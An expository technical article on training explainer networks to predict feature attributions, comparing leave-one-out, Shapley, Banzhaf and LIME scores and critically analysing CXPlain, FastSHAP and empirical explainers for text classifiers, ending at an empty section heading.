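# Training explainer networks by regression on per-example attribution targets

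## Feature attributions and what it means to predict them with a network

A feature attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each part of an input, called a feature, contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. Features may be a patient's age and blood pressure, the words of a sentence, or the patches of an image. For a model that takes an input $x$ with $d$ features and outputs a number $f(x)$, such as the probability of one class, the attribution is a vector $a(x) = (a_1, \dots, a_d)$. A score is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. The scores apply only to $x$, and each input has its own attribution.

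Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute such scores. Some use the model's gradients, the derivatives of its output with respect to its input, and can be quick. Many others remove features and record how the output changes, which requires running the model many times for each explanation. An explainer network is a second model that avoids these repeated runs by predicting the scores from the input $x$ in one forward pass. The model being explained is called the target model.

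### Taking a feature away

Most models cannot run on an input with a missing feature, so "removing" a feature requires a convention for what replaces it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) catalogues the conventions behind 26 explanation methods. The simplest sets the feature to zero or another default, such as a gray pixel or the feature's mean. Another substitutes values from other examples and averages the model's outputs. A stricter version, the conditional average, uses only values that fit the remaining features. For example, if a record keeps a height of two meters but loses the weight, the plain average may pair that height with a child's weight, while the conditional average uses only the weights of very tall people. The two averages agree only when the features are statistically independent, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026)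 points out.

All of these conventions have drawbacks. Zero is a legitimate value for many features, and a model may treat a black patch as a black object. Averaging multiplies the number of model runs. The conditional average has the best theoretical justification, because Covert, Lundberg and Lee prove that no other convention keeps the model's predictions consistent with the laws of probability under the true data distribution, but it requires knowing that distribution, which nobody does exactly. One workaround is to train the model to handle missing features. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) set the removed image patches to zero, but they had first fine-tuned their classifier on randomly masked images.

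Whatever the convention, $f(x_S)$ denotes the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ keep their values. An explainer network inherits the convention used to compute its training scores and cannot correct it.

### Four ways to turn removals into scores

A toy model with three features, each present or absent, shows the differences. Its output is the sum of two terms: 1 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, and 0.5 if feature 3 is present. With all three present, the output is 1.5. Features 1 and 2 are redundant, since either one alone adds the full 1 and having both adds nothing more.

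The leave-one-out effect is the change in output when one feature goes and all the others stay. With $D$ for the set of all features,

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{D \setminus \{i\}}).$$

Dropping either feature 1 or feature 2 from the toy model leaves the output at 1.5, because the other is enough to keep it there. Dropping feature 3 lowers the output by 0.5. The leave-one-out effects are therefore (0, 0, 0.5), even though dropping features 1 and 2 together would lower the output from 1.5 to 0.5. Covert, Lundberg and Lee warn that groups of correlated features can likewise matter a great deal together but score near zero individually. Leave-one-out effects can also be too large. If a model outputs 1 only when two features are both present, each has an effect of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output.

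The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to split the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Write $\Delta_i(S) = f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)$ for the contribution that feature $i$ makes when it joins a set $S$ that lacks it. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of these contributions over all such sets:

$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-1-|S|)!}{d!}\, \Delta_i(S).$$

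The Shapley value is easier to understand if we start from an empty input, add the features one at a time in random order, and credit each with the resulting change in output. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the toy model, feature 1 is added before feature 2 in three of the six orders. Its credit is 1 in those orders and 0 in the others, so its Shapley value is 0.5. By symmetry, feature 2's is also 0.5. Feature 3 always adds 0.5, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

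These add up to 1.5, the difference between the output with every feature and the output with none. Game theorists call this property efficiency. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency and three other properties: features that contribute equally get equal scores (symmetry), a feature that never changes the output gets a score of zero (dummy), and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores (linearity). *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for explanation, largely because of that uniqueness.

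The two sets of scores differ for redundant features because a leave-one-out effect measures a feature's contribution only when all the other features are present. If another feature supplies the same information, that contribution is zero. The Shapley value also averages over cases where the other feature is missing, so it can be nonzero. Zero is the right answer for an engineer who wants to know what happens if one sensor fails, but it is badly misleading for someone who wants to know which features the prediction depends on. The Shapley value is not a ground truth about the model either. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists several objections to it, including its sensitivity to correlated features and its misleading scores for certain model structures.

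The Banzhaf value, which began as a measure of power in voting bodies, averages the same contributions but gives every subset equal weight:

$$\psi_i(x) = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \Delta_i(S).$$

For the toy model, the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value. The two differ with three interchangeable features instead of two, where the Shapley value gives each feature a third of the point and the Banzhaf value gives each a quarter. The Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency, because it leaves the remaining quarter unassigned.

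LIME takes a different route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed to make many damaged copies of the input, run the model on each, and fit a simple linear model to the results. For an image, the damage consists of graying out some of its superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels. The coefficients of the fit are the scores:

$$\min_{a_0, \dots, a_d} \sum_{S \subseteq D} \pi(S) \Big( f(x_S) - a_0 - \sum_{i \in S} a_i \Big)^2 + \Omega(a).$$

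The weights $\pi(S)$ are larger for copies close to the original, and the penalty $\Omega$ limits the number of nonzero scores. Covert, Lundberg and Lee showed that without the penalty, LIME's formula gives each of the other three attributions for a particular choice of weights. Putting all the weight on the full input and the copies with a single feature missing makes the coefficients equal to the leave-one-out effects. Equal weights give the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value comes from $\pi(S) = (d-1) / \big[ \binom{d}{|S|} |S| (d-|S|) \big]$, which favors very small and very large subsets. The weights can also vary continuously between these cases. For example, if each removed feature divides a copy's weight by nine, the toy model's scores are (0.1, 0.1, 0.5), not far from the leave-one-out effects.

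The four differ even more in how much computation they require. The table measures this in queries, where one query is one run of the target model on one input, and assumes a removal convention that needs one run per subset.

| Attribution | Queries for exact scores | With 196 image patches | Scores in the toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $d + 1$ | 197 | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| Shapley | $2^d$ | about $10^{59}$ | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
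| Banzhaf | $2^d$ | about $10^{59}$ | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| LIME, all subsets | $2^d$ | about $10^{59}$ | depends on the weights |

Exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently for some models. For a linear model with removal by zeroing, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight times its value (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023, *Fast Shapley Value Estimation*), and TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for decision trees in polynomial time. In general, though, the exact computation is NP-hard, so practitioners sample. They can draw random orders of the features, which takes $d + 1$ queries per order, or they can solve the weighted fit on a random selection of subsets, as the popular KernelSHAP does. Its default for 196 patches is 2,440 subsets per image. LIME also samples, and in 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, an image classifier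 from Google, which is tolerable for a single prediction but impractical for a million.

### Replacing the computation with a prediction

Amortization means replacing a slow computation, repeated for every example, with a learned model that predicts its result. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces this use of the term to variational inference, a family of methods for approximating probability distributions. In an example Amos gives from that field, a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of 1,024 optimization problems that took 8 seconds to solve from scratch to the same quality. Such speedups are possible because similar problems tend to have similar solutions, and a network can learn the pattern.

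For attributions, the pattern is a map from inputs to scores. Suppose that removal in the toy model means setting a feature to 0, and that the explainer network should predict Shapley values. For the input (1, 1, 1) it must return (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). For (1, 0, 1) it must return (1, 0, 0.5), because feature 2 can no longer substitute for feature 1. The network therefore has to learn that feature 1 gets a score of 1 when feature 2 is absent and 0.5 when both are present. A lookup table would be enough for the toy model's eight possible inputs, but with photographs almost every input is new, so the network has to generalize.

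The direct way to train it is regression. Someone computes the scores $a(x)$ for a set of training examples, and the network, with parameters $\theta$, adjusts its predictions $a(x;\theta)$ to minimize the average squared distance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \| a(x;\theta) - a(x) \|^2 \right].$$

If the explainer predicts (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) for the toy input (1, 1, 1), its squared error is 0.02 against the Shapley values and 0.52 against the leave-one-out effects. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a typical version for text classifiers. It trains a network built on the language model BERT to output one score per token (a word or piece of a word), using precomputed Shapley estimates as labels. The trained explainer can then score a new text without querying the target model.

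One alternative to regression is to compute each explanation separately. This requires no training, carries no risk of poor generalization, and lets the user improve accuracy with more queries, so it is usually the sensible choice for a handful of predictions. The other main alternative is objective-based amortization, which needs no labels. Shapley values and LIME scores both minimize a weighted squared error $h$, so one can train the network to make that error small directly, with the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x [ h(a(x;\theta); x) ]$. FastSHAP, which *OperatorSHAP* (2026) contrasts with the sample-by-sample approach, works this way for Shapley values. This training must evaluate the objective, which requires the target model's outputs on subsets of features. Amos judges regression most suitable where each problem has one solution and computing it is at least semi-tractable.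 Shapley values are unique, but the amount of computation they require makes the second condition harder to meet.

With either kind of amortization, the network's error on a new input is fixed once training ends, whereas a sampling estimate improves with more samples. The network may also fail to learn the attributions at all, as happened at first in *GRAIL* (2026), a method for explaining time-series models such as classifiers of heart recordings. Its exact procedure needs one query per feature plus one for every order sampled, and a convolutional explainer replaces these queries with a single pass. But a plain convolutional network cannot express scores that depend on position, and GRAIL's explainer predicted only the average of its targets until it received position as an extra input.

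Speed is the easy part, and an explainer network's usefulness also depends on the answers to three other questions. The first is what it should learn to predict. The leave-one-out effect takes little compute but misses redundancy between features, while the Shapley value accounts for redundancy but takes more compute. There are other options too. CXPlain, for instance, trains its explainer to predict how much the target model's loss rises when a feature is removed. The choice matters in practice as well as in toy models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

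Exact Shapley values for 196 patches are infeasible to compute, and even near-exact ones take a lot of computation. Covert, Kim and colleagues sampled a million subsets per image to get reference values, and did so for only 100 images. If a network needed thousands of training labels of that quality, amortization would save little computation. Their case for amortization depends on the claim that noisier labels, which take much less computation, can be enough to train the network.

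Predicted attributions are hard to check on new inputs because there is normally no exact score to compare them with. The explainer is used to avoid computing that score. Even a perfect match would not fully establish that an attribution is right. An explainer that reproduced the toy model's leave-one-out effects without error would assign zero to two features, even though removing both together eliminates two thirds of the output.

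## CXPlain: learning how much the loss rises when a feature is removed

Schwab and Karlen (2019) designed CXPlain to explain any model from its outputs alone. It is a simple case of regression-based amortization because its labels take only one query per feature plus one. The labels resemble leave-one-out effects, but they measure the change in the target model's loss instead of its output. A loss measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer, so the labels depend on that answer as well as on the model. Common losses are squared error for numbers and cross-entropy for classes.

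### From losses to shares

For a training example with input $x$ and correct answer $y$, the procedure first runs the target model on the full input and records the loss $L(y, f(x))$. It then removes feature $i$, keeps all the others, runs the model again and takes the difference:

$$\delta_i = L(y, f(x_{D \setminus \{i\}})) - L(y, f(x)).$$

After doing this for every feature, it divides each difference by their sum to get shares:

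$$\omega_i = \frac{\delta_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \delta_j}.$$

These shares form the Granger-causal target, which is the label for that example. For the toy model with input (1, 0, 1), the output and the correct answer are both 1.5, so the squared loss starts at 0. Without feature 1, the output is 0.5 and the loss is 1. Without feature 3, the output is 1 and the loss is 0.25. Feature 2 was already absent, so removing it changes nothing. The differences in loss are (1, 0, 0.25), and the shares are (0.8, 0, 0.2).

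The explainer network receives only $x$ and outputs its own shares $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_d$. Its last layer is a softmax, which makes all outputs positive and makes them sum to 1. Training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of shares, averaged over the training examples:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\omega, \hat a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \omega_i \log \frac{\omega_i}{\hat a_i}.$$

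If the explainer predicts (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) for the toy input, the divergence is about 0.15. It reaches 0 only when the predicted shares equal the target shares.

Labeling $N$ training examples takes $N(d+1)$ queries, and training then needs no more. To keep $d$ small for images, Schwab and Karlen remove square patches instead of pixels. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels but only 196 patches of 16 by 16, so its label takes 197 queries. Removing a single pixel would hardly change the output anyway. They replace the missing values with zeros or with the average over the dataset, though they concede that drawing on the feature's distribution could be more principled. For text, they delete the word. They tried this on a random forest of 64 decision trees that classified Twitter messages as positive or negative and had no gradients to use. Emotionally loaded words received high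 scores.

A referee for *CXPlain* (2019) asked why one should train a network at all once one has the shares, according to the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where the method appeared. Schwab and Karlen agree that the shares can serve directly as the explanation when the correct answers are known, as they are while a model is in development. The explainer is for new inputs whose correct answers nobody knows yet.

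The explainer also saves queries, but only after it has handled about $N$ new inputs. Computing the leave-one-out effects on the output directly takes $d + 1$ queries per new input and needs no correct answer, while producing the explainer's training labels takes $N(d+1)$ queries. This comparison excludes the time spent training the explainer.

### Origin in attentive mixtures of experts

Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2018) used the formula for the shares before CXPlain, in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*. They built a network that outputs importance scores along with its predictions. Each feature has its own small network, called an expert, and the model multiplies each expert's contribution by an attention weight before adding the contributions up. The attention weights are meant to double as importance scores, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this and can even put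 all the weight on one expert. So they added a second term to the training loss, the KL divergence between the attention weights and the shares.

In that model, the loss without feature $i$ came from an auxiliary network that had learned to predict the answer from the other experts alone. CXPlain instead runs the finished target model on a masked input, so it works with any model. The rise in loss then measures something different, because a network trained without a feature can learn to use substitutes for it, while a finished model can't. Part of the rise may come from the masked input being unlike anything in the model's training data.

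Schwab and colleagues correctly point out that features that help only in combination get equal credit. If a model outputs 1 only when two features are both present, and the correct answer is 1, removing either feature raises the squared loss by 1. Dividing each increase by their total gives shares of (0.5, 0.5), which equal the Shapley values and avoid the double counting of plain leave-one-out effects.

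CXPlain takes less computation than Shapley values because it removes one feature at a time. The CXPlain paper mistakenly attributes the difference to measuring prediction error instead of output, since exact Shapley values of the loss would still require evaluating every subset of features.

### The argument for calling it causal

The "CX" stands for "causal explanations", using the definition of causality that the economist Clive Granger gave in 1969. Under this definition, $X$ causes $Y$ if all the available information predicts $Y$ better than the same information without $X$. The definition assumes that the available information includes every relevant variable and that $X$ comes before $Y$ in time. Observational data generally cannot confirm either assumption.

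Schwab and Karlen argue that a machine-learning model is a special case where both assumptions hold. The inputs come before the output, because the model computes the output from them. If the hardware and software are deterministic, only the inputs can influence the output. So if the model predicts worse without a feature, that feature caused the model to predict better, and the rise in loss measures how much better.

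This argument establishes the two assumptions only for the model's output. The loss compares that output with the correct answer, for which neither assumption is safe. For example, a disease comes before the symptoms a model uses to diagnose it, and no patient record contains everything relevant to the disease.

The conclusion can be rescued on simpler grounds, I.e. without Granger.

Removing a feature is an experiment on the model that changes one input and holds the others fixed, so the change causes any rise in loss. But the size of that rise is specific to the replacement used, such as turning a patch black, and another replacement could have a different effect.

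Schwab and Karlen state that the scores do not indicate causal relationships between variables in the real world. A weather model may do much worse without its barometer reading, but barometers do not cause storms. The paper's causal terminology led one NeurIPS referee to expect structural causal models (Judea Pearl's framework of equations for predicting the results of interventions), and the referee was disappointed to find Granger's definition deep in the paper. Another feared that most readers would misunderstand which kind of causality the paper meant. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Ahmad, 2024) still discusses CXPlain among the causal approaches, as one that works with any model.

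### Where the target breaks down

For the squared loss, the differences have an exact relation to the leave-one-out effects. If $a_i$ is the leave-one-out effect of feature $i$ and $r = y - f(x)$ is the model's error on the full input, then

$$\delta_i = (r + a_i)^2 - r^2 = a_i^2 + 2 r a_i.$$

The toy model produces very different labels depending on the input and the correct answer:

| Input | Correct answer | Model output | Rises in loss | Target shares |
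|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | (0, 0, 0.25) | (0, 0, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | undefined (0/0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | (0, 0, −0.25) | (0, 0, 1) |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1.2 | 1.5 | (0.40, 0, −0.05) | (1.14, 0, −0.14) |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | (1, 0, 0.25) | (0.8, 0, 0.2) |
| (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | (2, 0, 0.75) | (0.73, 0, 0.27) |

When all three features are present and the prediction is correct, feature 3 receives all of the attribution, although it supplies only a third of the output. Leave-one-out effects already miss the redundant pair, and normalization makes this worse by assigning the pair's share to feature 3. A NeurIPS referee objected that masking features one by one amounts to assuming that their contributions are additive, which is very unlikely for a deep network. Grouping can help if one knows which features duplicate each other. If features 1 and 2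 form one group, removing the group raises the loss by 1, and the shares become 0.8 for the group and 0.2 for feature 3. Image patches group pixels in the same way, so the patch size affects the scores as well as the amount of computation.

When only the redundant features are present, every difference is 0 and the shares are 0/0, so there is no label to train on. Exact zeros are probably rare in real models, but tiny differences are also a problem because dividing by the sum discards the scale. Rises of 0.000001 and 0.000003 give shares of 25% and 75%, just as rises of 0.1 and 0.3 do, so an input where no single feature matters gets a label that looks as decisive as any other. Such inputs will often occur with a very accurate classifier, since its confidence may barely change when one patch is removed.

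A difference is negative when the model predicts better without the feature. In the table's third row, the correct answer is 1 and feature 3 causes the entire error. Its difference and the sum are both −0.25, so its share is 1, the same label it gets in the first row, where it made the prediction right. In the fourth row, one share is negative and another is above 1, and the KL divergence is undefined because it takes the logarithm of a negative number. Schwab and Karlen describe the shares as lying between 0 and 1, but their formula guarantees this only if no difference is negative, and they give no rule for the other cases. Setting negative differences to zero would hide the harmful feature in both rows, because the fourth would become (1, 0, 0) and the third would become another 0/0.

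The shares also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. When the prediction is exactly right, $r = 0$ and each difference is the square of the leave-one-out effect, so a feature that lowers the output by 1 gets the same share as one that raises it by 1. Squaring also exaggerates large effects, so in the fifth row, effects of 1 and 0.5 become shares of 0.8 and 0.2.

The last three rows have the same input and model output, but their labels differ because their correct answers differ. The explainer receives only $x$, so it makes the same prediction for all three. Under the KL divergence, its best prediction is the average of the labels. If the correct answer for (1, 0, 1) is 1.5 half the time and 2 the other half, the explainer should learn to predict (0.76, 0, 0.24), which is not the label of any example. This matters little when the input nearly determines the answer, as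 with clean photographs of animals, but it matters more when similar inputs have different outcomes, as in predicting which patients will return to hospital.

The averaging also makes the method less useful for diagnosing mistakes. One of the referees thought that people mostly need explanations for outliers and failures, which are rare enough that speed is not essential. The referee doubted that a learned explainer would match the target model on these cases. The averaging supports that doubt, because if the model is usually right on a kind of input, the explainer mostly learns the shares that go with correct predictions and will predict similar shares when the model is wrong. The same referee noticed that the target gives no weight to a feature that only changes which mistake the model makes. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a 10% chance of being a cat and an 80% chance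 of being a dog. If removing a patch changes "dog" to "fox" but leaves "cat" at 10%, the cross-entropy stays the same and the patch gets a share of zero.

### Tests on digits and animals

Schwab and Karlen tested the method on two image classifiers. One distinguished handwritten 8s from 3s in MNIST, a standard collection of digits, with 99.85% accuracy. The other distinguished gorillas from zebras in ImageNet photographs, with 96.73% accuracy. They used patches of 2 by 2 pixels for the digits and 16 by 16 for the photographs, so that every explanation was a 14 by 14 map of scores.

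For each of 100 test images per task, the CXPlain paper blanked out the pixels that a method ranked highest (the top 10% for digits and the top 30% for photographs) and measured how far the classifier's log-odds fell. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$, so a drop in confidence from 99% to 50% lowers them by 4.6. A larger fall means the method found pixels that mattered more to the classifier.

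The CXPlain paper tried two kinds of explainer on the digits. A multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors, did significantly worse than a U-net, a convolutional network designed to label each pixel of an image. The U-net version was about as good as the best competitor, DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks. On the photographs, the U-net version significantly outperformed the best competitor, LIME. Two gradient-based methods did poorly on both tasks.

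CXPlain was also much faster than LIME and SHAP (the sampling-based Shapley method), and about as fast as the gradient-based methods. Part of the gap with LIME and SHAP came from running them on 10,000 altered copies of each image, whereas removing the patches one at a time would have taken 197 queries. Training the U-net took a little over eight minutes for the digits and six for the photographs, not counting the time to compute the labels.

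Schwab and Karlen also observed that CXPlain concentrated on the gorilla in one photograph, whereas SHAP and LIME gave considerable importance to the wall behind it. They counted this in CXPlain's favor, but it is weak evidence. A classifier that only has to separate gorillas from zebras may well use the background, and if it does, an explanation that leaves out the wall is less accurate.

### Does a masking test favor a target built by masking?

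Another NeurIPS referee suspected that the test was biased, because falling log-odds might correlate more closely with CXPlain's training target than with what the other methods compute. For a single patch the suspicion is exactly right. Let $p$ be the classifier's probability for the correct class and $p_i$ the same probability with patch $i$ blanked out. With the cross-entropy loss, the rise in loss is

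$$\delta_i = \log p - \log p_i,$$

and the fall in log-odds is

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} - \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Both grow as $p_i$ shrinks, so they rank the patches identically. If the test blanked out only one patch, an explainer that reproduced the target perfectly would be guaranteed the best possible score.

The actual test blanked out about 20 of the 196 patches for digits and 59 for photographs, and the advantage is no longer guaranteed when that many are removed. In the toy model with all features present, the most damaging single removal is feature 3, which the target ranks first. But the most damaging pair is features 1 and 2, which lowers the output by 1, while any pair that includes feature 3 lowers it by only 0.5. So the target can do poorly on a test that removes many features at once, because it doesn't account for redundancy. CXPlain's good results at 30% are therefore some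 evidence for the method, but the test resembles CXPlain's own training more than the Shapley value's average over subsets of every size.

Blanking out patches raises a second problem, which affects both the test and the labels. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues call distribution shift a major concern for tests that alter the inputs of a finished model. A photograph with 59 black squares is unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may respond to the squares themselves. An explainer trained on those responses could do well in such a test partly because it has learned how the classifier responds to black squares.

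### A later comparison

In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) compared CXPlain with their own method, using a test that avoids the black squares. They explained image classifiers for two ten-class datasets, CIFAR-10 (small pictures) and Imagenette (a subset of ImageNet). Both methods used the same explainer architecture, so the comparison is mostly between training objectives. To judge the explanations, they trained a separate evaluation model on randomly masked images to imitate the original classifier's output from the remaining patches.

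They removed patches from 1,000 images, most important first, and recorded how often the evaluation model still agreed with the original classifier. The exclusion score is the average agreement over all fractions removed, and lower is better. They also started from nothing and added patches in the same order to get the inclusion score, where higher is better.

| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion |
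|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP, zeros | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| KernelSHAP, surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

CXPlain ranks in the middle on exclusion and has the lowest inclusion score on both datasets, although some margins are within the statistical uncertainty. It clearly beats DeepSHAP on exclusion but loses to it on inclusion. One would expect this pattern because CXPlain's labels come from images with a single patch missing, so they contain no information about how the model behaves when only a few patches are present. In the toy model, the target ranks feature 3 first, but keeping only feature 3 gives an output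 of 0.5, compared with 1 when keeping only feature 1.

The comparison is also biased, this time toward FastSHAP. FastSHAP learned from a surrogate model, a copy of the classifier trained to cope with missing patches, and the evaluation model was trained in nearly the same way. The two KernelSHAP rows give an idea of the size of this advantage. Switching from zeros to the surrogate improved KernelSHAP's CIFAR-10 scores by 0.10 on exclusion and 0.08 on inclusion. CXPlain trails FastSHAP on those scores by 0.14 and 0.07. If CXPlain's labels came from zero-masking, as in the original experiments, the way patches were removed could account for much of the difference. It would not explain why CXPlain also trails GradCAM, a gradient-based method that had no surrogate either, on all four scores.

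CXPlain is fast once trained, but whether it saves time overall depends on the number of images and the method it replaces. Both explainer networks took about 2.4 seconds for 1,000 images. For the Imagenette images, KernelSHAP with zeros took 18 hours, DeepSHAP six minutes and GradCAM 18 seconds. Training CXPlain on Imagenette took 93 minutes. At these rates, it makes up for its training time after about 85 images if the alternative is KernelSHAP, 16,000 if it is DeepSHAP and 360,000 if it is GradCAM.

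Jethani and colleagues remark that the same training procedure works in theory with labels from any attribution method, not just the Granger-causal target. They did not try it with Shapley values because they judged that a large training set of them would require too much computation.

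## Learning to reproduce an existing attribution method

Using CXPlain means accepting a new definition of importance along with the explainer network. A more cautious approach is to run an attribution method that people already trust on a training set, as accurately as the available compute allows, and fit a network to its scores. This keeps the trusted method's definition of importance and changes only how the scores are computed.

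In *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021) trained networks to reproduce existing attributions for text classifiers. They do not regard these networks as a new explanation method. They intend them for uses where errors matter less, such as a search engine that shows users which words of a query probably mattered, and advise against them where explanations must have guaranteed properties.

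### How explaining a model can cost more than training it

They wanted to reduce energy use. Training a classifier on 100,000 examples for ten epochs takes a million forward and a million backward passes. Shapley value sampling averages each feature's credit over random orderings of the features. With 20 orderings, explaining one 512-token text takes 20 × 512 = 10,240 passes, so about 195 explanations take as many passes as the entire training.

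Integrated gradients, the other method they studied, takes less computation. It moves from a baseline input $b$ (here, a text of padding tokens) to the real input in $s$ equal steps and averages the gradient along the way. With $g_i$ for the derivative of the model's output with respect to feature $i$, the score is

$$a_i(x) = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{s} \sum_{k=1}^{s} g_i\big(b + \tfrac{k}{s}(x - b)\big).$$

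Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so a 20-step explanation takes 40 passes. Producing 50,000 explanations takes as many passes as the training.

Schwarzenberg and colleagues write the trade-off between accuracy and cost as a single objective:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \left[ \alpha\, D\big(a(x), a(x;\theta)\big) + \beta\, \frac{C_\theta(x)}{C(x)} \right], \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1.$$

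Here $D$ is a distance between 0 and 1, $C(x)$ is the compute the original method uses on $x$, and $C_\theta(x)$ is the compute the explainer uses. If $\alpha = 1$, only accuracy counts, and the best explainer is the original method itself. They fixed the explainer's compute at one pass through a network about as large as the classifier and trained it for accuracy alone, so they never minimized this objective directly.

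### Four explainers against a cheaper version of the original

They trained four explainers, two for each method. Each explainer starts as a copy of the classifier's encoder, the part that turns tokens into internal representations, with a new output layer that gives every token a score. The loss is the squared error between these scores and the target attributions. The targets explain the class the classifier predicts, so training doesn't require the correct answers, as CXPlain does, and can use any suitable text.

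An obvious way to save computation without an explainer is to run the original method with fewer samples. Schwarzenberg and colleagues used this as a demanding baseline and tested how many samples it needed to come closer to the labels than the explainer did.

| Classifier and task | Method | Training labels | Samples per label | Samples needed to beat the explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | Integrated gradients | 25,000 | 20 | more than 5 |
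| RoBERTa, news topics | Integrated gradients | 108,000 | 25 | 18 |
| XLNet, whether one sentence follows from another | Shapley sampling | about 100,000 | 20 | more than 10 |
| ELECTRA, paraphrases | Shapley sampling | about 50,000 | 20 | more than 19 |

For XLNet and a text of 100 tokens, this means that one pass through the explainer replaces about 1,100 passes through the classifier.

The explainer follows integrated gradients more closely in some reviews than in others. In one film review, the words "favorites" and "irritated" seem to be obvious signs of sentiment, but both integrated gradients and the explainer gave them little weight. In another, the explainer gave "tormented" a strongly negative score although integrated gradients had not highlighted it. Schwarzenberg and colleagues suspect that the explainer sometimes scores a word by its usual effect on the classifier, even where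 the context makes that effect irrelevant. They call this speculative, but it would be a natural error for a network that learns from many examples.

### What noisy labels do to the measured error

The Shapley labels are themselves estimates. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a feature's credit in one random order, so that a label based on 20 orders has variance $\sigma^2/20$. If the explainer's squared distance from the exact Shapley value is $e$, its average squared error against the label of a new text is

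$$e + \frac{\sigma^2}{20}.$$

Even a perfect explainer would therefore have a measured error of $\sigma^2/20$. A baseline that draws $s$ fresh orders has a measured error of $\sigma^2/s + \sigma^2/20$. The noise adds the same amount to both errors, so the comparison is fair, and the explainer is more accurate whenever $e < \sigma^2/s$.

In the toy model with all features present, features 1 and 2 each get a credit of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so $\sigma^2$ is 0.25 for each. Feature 3 always gets 0.5. An explainer that predicts the exact values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a measured error of 0.025, summed over the features. An estimate from ten fresh orders has a true error of 0.05 and a measured error of 0.075.

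In the table, the XLNet explainer is about as good as 10 or 11 orders, so by the same arithmetic about a third of its measured error is label noise. The ELECTRA explainer beat 19 orders, so noise makes up about half of its measured error or more. Its predictions must be roughly as accurate as its labels, and possibly more accurate, since a network can average out noise across similar texts.

This reasoning assumes that the baseline used fresh orders. If it had reused 19 of the label's 20 orders, its measured error would have been only $\sigma^2/380$, and no explainer could have beaten it. The ELECTRA result suggests that the baseline did not reuse them.

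Integrated gradients are different because the steps are fixed, so the labels have no random error. The gap between a 20-step label and the exact integral is label bias, which the explainer learns. Testing against other 20-step labels cannot reveal this bias. The baseline method also tends to share part of it, which makes that method look better than it is.

### When the explainer pays for its labels

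Schwarzenberg and colleagues conclude that the explainer quickly saves more time than its training takes. This is true if only training is counted, but most of the computation went into producing the labels. The last column below adds the training and labeling times and divides the total by the time saved per explanation.

| Classifier | Computing the labels | Training the explainer | Test set, original method | Test set, explainer | Explanations to break even |
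|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 hours | under 4 hours | 7 hours | 7 minutes | 36,000 |
| RoBERTa | 31 hours | about 2 hours | 2 hours | 3 minutes | 115,000 |
| XLNet | 600 hours | under 7 hours | 48 hours | 2 minutes | 126,000 |
| ELECTRA | 126 hours | under 1 hour | 18 hours | 2 minutes | 57,000 |

For XLNet, the explainer would save as much computing time as its training took after about 1,450 explanations. Including the time needed to produce the labels raises that number to 126,000. These figures are rough because the runs used different graphics processors, and the original methods handled one text at a time while the explainers worked in batches. Even so, someone with 20,000 texts to explain would do better to run the original method, unless far fewer labels are enough to train the explainer.

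### Five thousand labels for restaurant reviews

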